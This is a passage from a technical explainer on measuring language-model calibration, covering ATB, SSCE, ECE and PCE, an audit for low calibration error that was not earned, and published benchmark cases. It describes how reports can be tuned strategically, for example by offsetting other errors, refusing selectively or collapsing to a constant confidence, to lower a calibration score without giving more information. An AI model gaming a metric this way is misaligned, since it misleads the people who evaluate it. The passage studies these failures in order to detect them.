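Two bins are enough because the boundary can fall anywhere. The gradually changing weights in smooth calibration error are equivalent to a combination of many steps, each at a different boundary. Hartline and colleagues used this fact to prove that a version of ATB with absolute values is within a constant factor of smooth calibration error. That version is not truthful, but the proof shows that ATB detects the same kinds of miscalibration as smooth calibration error. Computing ATB exactly requires little more than sorting the reports.

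If the model also chooses its answers, ATB needs the correction by Lu and colleagues mentioned earlier. They add the share of wrong answers, divided by *N*. For a calibrated model, the expected total is then 1/*N* times the average of

$$1 - y + (r - y)^2,$$

which is 1 minus RLCR's reward. The two repairs therefore rank calibrated models in the same order.

### Dependent outcomes

The proof assumes that the outcomes are independent given their true probabilities. Without independence, a bin's variance also depends on how its outcomes are correlated, and a forecaster can lower the expected error by separating answers that tend to be right or wrong together.

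Suppose two answers are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Honest reports of 0.5 have an expected ATB of 0.25. Reporting 0.21 for one answer and 0.79 for the other lowers it to about 0.20. Repeated attempts at the same question often share a mistake, so a test based on ATB should use one answer per question.

Independence may also not help when a forecaster learns each outcome before the next report, because later reports can then depend on earlier outcomes. In the blocks of three events described earlier, the strategic forecaster's ATB is zero, while the honest forecaster's is positive.

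For such sequences, Haghtalab and colleagues propose the subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE). It is the average total smooth calibration error over random subsets of the predictions, where each prediction is included with probability one half.

With subsampling, a forecaster can't reliably cancel one error with another, because the measure may include only one of the two. In the three-event blocks, the honest forecaster has an error of 0.5 on the coin toss, which the measure includes half the time. The strategic forecaster has two opposite errors of 0.5. Half the time, the measure includes both or neither, so they add up to zero. Otherwise it includes only one, which leaves an error of 0.5 in either direction. Both forecasters therefore have the same expected SSCE, about 2.8 for 100 blocks.

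Haghtalab and colleagues proved that an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is always within a constant factor of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. Honesty is therefore always close to optimal, but a dishonest forecaster may still do somewhat better. No useful calibration measure can be perfectly truthful for all sequences, as explained in an earlier section.

They also proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can keep SSCE to order √*N*, even against an opponent who chooses the events. This is impossible for ECE.

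### How much honesty pays

A truthful measure can still give very little reward for honesty. If the true probabilities *p* are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, as in an earlier example, always reporting 0.5 gives a worse Brier score than reporting honestly. The difference is the average of (0.5 − *p*)², which is 1/108, or about 0.0093 per report.

Under ATB, every constant report is in the same bin, so the advantage for honesty depends on the square of the total difference between 0.5 and the true probabilities. Positive and negative differences partly cancel in that total. Its expected square is *N*/108, and dividing by *N*² gives an advantage of about 0.0093/*N*.

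| Number of predictions | Advantage of honesty, average Brier score | Chance variation in Brier score | Advantage of honesty, ATB | Chance variation in ATB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0093 | 0.0093 | 0.000093 | 0.0035 |
| 10,000 | 0.0093 | 0.00093 | 0.00000093 | 0.000035 |

The chance variation is the standard deviation for honest reports under the Brier score and for the constant report under ATB. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters more clearly as the number of predictions grows, but under ATB the advantage stays below 3 percent of the chance variation for a set of any size. Multiplying ATB by *N* would not change this percentage, because it would enlarge the advantage and the chance variation equally.

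The advantage disappears if the forecaster knows all the questions in advance and reports the exact average of their true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the only best policy when the questions are drawn at random and the forecaster must choose a policy beforehand. A model that answers each question separately is in this position, but it still has only a tiny incentive to learn which questions are hard.

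ATB also makes the best report for one answer depend on the other reports. Suppose a set contains 100 answers reported at 0.9, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. If a new answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the report that minimises expected ATB is about 0.32, because an underconfident report offsets some of the existing overconfidence. Honest reports are best for the set as a whole, but a single report can do better by offsetting errors in the others. Under the Brier score, the best report for the new answer is 0.7 whatever the other reports are.

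A developer should therefore train the model with a proper score for each answer. Because the model also chooses its answers, RLCR's combination of correctness and a Brier penalty is a good choice, as long as the optimiser doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and the model starts with a wide enough range of reports. A single ATB figure for the batch would cancel under GRPO like any other shared bonus, and leave-one-out credit would still reward the model for offsetting other errors.

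ATB is better suited to evaluation. Unlike the Brier score, it goes to zero as the number of answers grows if the model is calibrated, and stays above zero if it is not. With 1,000 answers, half of them right, the expected ATB is 0.00025 for a constant report of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a constant report of 0.6. Selecting the model with the lowest expected ATB also doesn't favour averaged reports, whereas selecting by ECE can.

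Lu and colleagues proved that truthful errors rank models by how informative their reports are, but only when the models are calibrated or nearly so. They warn that language models may not meet this condition after reinforcement learning. In that case, ATB mainly measures how miscalibrated the reports are, and comparing how informative they are requires a proper score.

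## Checking whether a low calibration error was earned

A model that recognises its mistakes can have the same ECE as one that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The invented data below show two such models answering the same 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard.

| Model | Questions | Report | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | 0.9 | 400 | 352 | 0.88 |
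| A | easy | 0.5 | 100 | 48 | 0.48 |
| A | hard | 0.9 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 |
| A | hard | 0.5 | 250 | 120 | 0.48 |
| A | hard | 0.2 | 200 | 36 | 0.18 |
| B | easy | 0.62 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| B | hard | 0.62 | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |

Both models get 600 answers right, and both have an average report of 0.62. Model A's imbalances are 9 at a report of 0.9, 7 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.2, which add up to 20. Model B has a single imbalance of 20, so both models have an ECE of 0.02.

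### The audit

A developer can tell the two models apart with seven checks, in this order.

| Check | Failure it detects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the questions before training and count refusals | padding and selective refusal | no refusals | no refusals |
| 2. Plot the distribution of reports | collapse to a few values | 450 at 0.9, 350 at 0.5, 200 at 0.2 | 1,000 at 0.62 |
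| 3. Compare with a constant report of 0.60, the model's accuracy | reports that add nothing to the accuracy figure | Brier score better by 0.075 | Brier score worse by 0.0004 |
| 4. Estimate the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model | chance error mistaken for miscalibration | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 5. Report Brier score and AUROC beside ECE | calibration without discrimination | 0.165 and 0.81 | 0.240 and 0.50 |
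| 6. Break ECE down by difficulty and source | errors that cancel between groups | 0.02 easy, 0.02 hard | 0.18 easy, 0.22 hard |
| 7. Re-score with three hard questions for every easy one | a result that depends on the mix | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The first check has to come before training, since padding or selective refusal can lower ECE without improving the reports. The developer also shouldn't use the test questions to choose between checkpoints. Refusals can change a result greatly. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of an Anthropic model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93 percent when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Those figures measure accuracy, but an ECE would be just as hard to interpret if the developer left out refused questions without saying so.

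The second check needs only a histogram of the reports. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, pairs every ECE figure with a calibration plot so readers can see when confidence has collapsed into a narrow range. A histogram with one bar, like Model B's, doesn't prove that the model is dishonest, because it might have no information about which answers are right. But a user can't rely on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

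### The constant report as a baseline

On these 1,000 answers, reporting 0.60 for every answer gives an ECE of 0, which is lower than either model's, so an ECE of 0.02 is not an achievement by itself. The developer should set the constant using accuracy on separate questions, because a constant fitted to the test answers always has an ECE of 0.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) made this comparison for an image classifier in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They used 10,000 images to estimate the classifier's accuracy and fit standard recalibration methods, then tested everything on another 40,000. One of these methods, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities.

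| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Constant report | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant report had by far the lowest ECE and the worst scores under both proper rules. Its proper scores were poor partly because they cover all 1,000 image classes, and the constant method divides the leftover probability equally among the 999 classes the model didn't choose. Even so, someone who saw only accuracy and ECE would have picked the constant report as best. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential calibration papers that report only those two measures, or variants of them.

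They recommend choosing a proper score first and then measuring calibration with the matching term from that score's decomposition. For the Brier score, this is the squared calibration term from the first section. They also propose a diagram that shows both calibration and sharpness, which is how much the reports separate cases with different success rates.

### How much of the error is chance

To estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have by chance, the developer keeps the reports and simulates new outcomes, making each answer right with a probability equal to its report. Over many simulations, the average ECE is 0.017 for Model A's reports and 0.012 for Model B's. The ECE reaches 0.02 in about a third of the simulations for Model A and about a fifth for Model B, so neither model's measured ECE is good evidence of miscalibration. Model A, the informative model, has the higher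 chance error because its reports fill three bins instead of one.

The same calculation can show whether chance explains a published ECE. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) computes ECE from 200 predictions in five bins. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task, but its ECE was 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 200 reports evenly over 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would have an expected ECE of about 0.05. Chance can't explain an error of 0.27, but it could explain a difference between 0.05 and 0.07.

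A bootstrap recomputes ECE on random resamples of the answers to show how much the estimate varies. It cannot replace this simulation because the resamples have the same upward bias as the original sample.

### Discrimination and breakdowns

Finlay and colleagues report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together. AUROC alone isn't enough, since halving every report would leave it unchanged.

Even together, the three measures may not show whether a model can recognise its own mistakes or only tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a third model reported 0.8 on every easy question and 0.4 on every hard one. It would have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.71. But its AUROC within each group would be 0.50, because it gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers in that group. Model A has an AUROC of 0.70 on the easy questions and 0.725 on the hard ones, so it does recognise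 some of its mistakes. Its overall AUROC is higher, at 0.81, because it also tends to report more confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

The difficulty labels should come from somewhere other than the answers being scored, such as the success rates of other models. If a developer called a question hard whenever the model got it wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

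Calibration error often differs widely between subsets of the data. When Ma and colleagues trained a model with DCPO to write code, its ECE averaged 0.175 over three benchmarks. It was 0.034 on HumanEval+, where the model solved 95 percent of the problems, and 0.267 on the newest version of LiveCodeBench they used, where it solved 28 percent. Similarly, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) report in *JUCAL* that neural classifiers, after standard recalibration, are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones.

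Re-scoring with a different mix of questions shows how much such differences could matter in use. Model B would have an ECE of zero if 55 percent of the questions were easy, but 0.12 if only 25 percent were. The most useful mix is the one the developer expects from real users.

### When accuracy alone lowers the error

If a model reports 1 for every answer, all its reports fall in one bin, and ECE is 1 minus its accuracy. Training that raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent would lower ECE from 0.40 to 0.20 without changing any of the reports. More generally, if a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so raising accuracy by a point while average confidence stays the same lowers ECE by a point. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively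 low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that always reports 1 and is right 95 percent of the time has an ECE of only 0.05.

A model that reports 0 every time has an ECE equal to its accuracy, so its ECE is lowest on the datasets where it gets the most questions wrong. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) appears to include a real example. One of its baselines measures confidence as the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns to its whole answer. This is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so it is often close to 0. The baseline had an ECE of 0.53 on TriviaQA, where the model got 60 percent right, and 0.13 on MuSiQue, where it got 13 percent right. On all ten datasets, ECE was within about 0.07 of accuracy.

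Ma and colleagues introduced a second measure because ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves". Positive calibration error (PCE) counts only the overconfident bins:

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{b:\ \text{conf}_b > \text{acc}_b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b).$$

The table shows what happened when they trained Qwen3-8B for correctness only, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

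| Source of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | none | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated by the model | correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |
| Token probabilities | none | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | correctness only | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

For stated confidence, ECE fell by 0.063 while accuracy rose by 0.110. Since the model was overconfident almost everywhere, its average confidence must have risen by about 0.05. Its ECE improved even though it became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

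PCE doesn't solve this problem. For a model that always reports 1, PCE is also 1 minus accuracy, and in the first two rows it fell by as much as ECE did. PCE helps separate overconfidence from underconfidence, but it can't serve as a target, because reporting 0 on every answer brings it to zero.

In the rows for token probabilities, PCE rose while ECE fell, which would support using PCE. But under the paper's formula, PCE can never exceed ECE because it sums only some of ECE's non-negative terms, and the last row has a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. Dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by *N* could produce such figures, but the paper doesn't define PCE that way.

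A better test is to have the model state its confidence in the same set of answers before and after training. Accuracy then can't change, so any change in ECE comes from the stated confidence. Where that isn't practical, the developer can publish accuracy along with the average confidence for right answers and for wrong answers.

### Published cases of low error with little information

Temperature scaling can lower ECE without making confidence more informative. For a yes-or-no confidence, it divides the log-odds by the temperature, which pulls every report towards 0.5. At a temperature of 5, reports of 0.90 and 0.99 become 0.61 and 0.71. Their order stays the same, so a single temperature for all the answers can't improve AUROC.

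Ni and colleagues compared two methods of this kind, Thermometer and DACA, with their own method, EliCal. EliCal first learns to predict how often a model's sampled answers agree, then adjusts its predictions using 1,000 questions with known answers. The middle columns show averages over five datasets that supplied EliCal's training questions, which did not include ComplexWebQuestions.

| Method | ECE, five datasets | AUROC, five datasets | ECE, ComplexWebQuestions | AUROC, ComplexWebQuestions |
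|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| DACA | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| EliCal | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

On ComplexWebQuestions, Thermometer had the lowest ECE and the least informative confidence. Ni and colleagues found that the two temperature-scaling methods mostly used temperatures between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions to near the average accuracy. They selected EliCal's checkpoints using the test questions from the five familiar datasets, so its figures on those datasets may be slightly too good, but that can't explain a 0.25 gap in AUROC. Temperature scaling is still a reasonable fix when the original confidence already ranks the answers well.

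*Know What You Don't Know* recalibrates a reward model that grades reasoning steps so that it predicts whether a partly finished solution will lead to a right answer. For solutions by Llama-3.2-1B to AIME problems, ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.004. But Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4 percent of these problems, so a constant prediction of 0 would also have had an ECE of about 0.004. When the paper used the recalibrated predictions to decide how many attempts each problem needed, every problem got the maximum of 64.

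Those low predictions were correct and improved on the original overconfidence, but they didn't require any ability to tell one solution from another. A variant of ECE that gives every bin equal weight was still 0.131 after recalibration, which suggests that the few higher predictions remained inaccurate. On the easier MATH-500 problems, of which the same model solved 23 percent, ECE fell only from 0.279 to 0.094.

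### Scoring the decisions that confidence supports

Someone who uses a model's answers often needs to know only whether to trust each one. *The ACUTE Protocol* proposes a measure of how well confidence supports that decision, called expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO). The user trusts an answer if its confidence is above a threshold τ, which is higher for riskier tasks. Trusting a right answer earns 1 − τ, and rejecting a wrong one earns τ. EURO divides the total by what a perfect judge of the answers would earn:

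$$\text{EURO}(\tau) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, Model A scores 0.74 and Model B scores 0.60. At 0.8 the scores are 0.81 and 0.73. Averaging over all thresholds gives AUC-EURO, which is 0.83 for Model A and 0.75 for Model B.

AUC-EURO, the averaged version, is closely related to the Brier score and equals 1 minus that score when exactly half the answers are right. This is why the paper's base-rate example scores 0.75 rather than near zero. EURO at a single threshold also shows whether confidence is useful at a particular level of risk. Suppose a model reports 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.25 whatever the task. At a threshold of 0.5, the user would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, but at 0.9 the user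 would reject them all. EURO at 0.9 is still 0.9 if half the answers are right, so a high score on a risky task may mean only that the user rejected everything.

In the paper's experiments on tool calls, where a model has to request the right function from another program, the choice of measure reversed the ranking of two methods. A kernel-regression baseline had a smoothed ECE of 0.02 and an AUC-EURO of 0.78. A classifier that used the model's internal activations had a worse smoothed ECE, 0.06, but a better AUC-EURO, 0.88.

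### A public leaderboard

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and also publishes a calibration error based on their stated confidence. This is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared gap across bins. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ECE, so the two aren't directly comparable.

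A very high error on this leaderboard is strong evidence of overconfidence. BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark* reports a calibration error of 89 percent for GPT-4o. When the benchmark came out, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy always claimed to be certain, its error would be above 90 percent, so GPT-4o did little better than claiming certainty every time.

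A lower error is harder to interpret. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, noticed that these two models had much lower errors than their predecessors and asked whether they were actually better calibrated. Rising accuracy alone can lower the error. Claude Fable 5 later scored 53 percent on the benchmark, and a model with that accuracy would have an error of only 47 percent if it claimed certainty on every question. Claude Fable 5 also refused 9 percent of the questions, so its calibration error would depend on whether refusals are counted and what confidence they are assigned.

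The published error also doesn't show whether a model can recognise its mistakes. Scale Labs says a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be similar to its accuracy, but Model B meets that standard as well as Model A does. Readers can at least compare a model's calibration error with 1 minus its accuracy, which is the error it would have if it always claimed certainty. They would need the Brier score and AUROC, or the individual reports and outcomes, to find out whether the confidence is informative.
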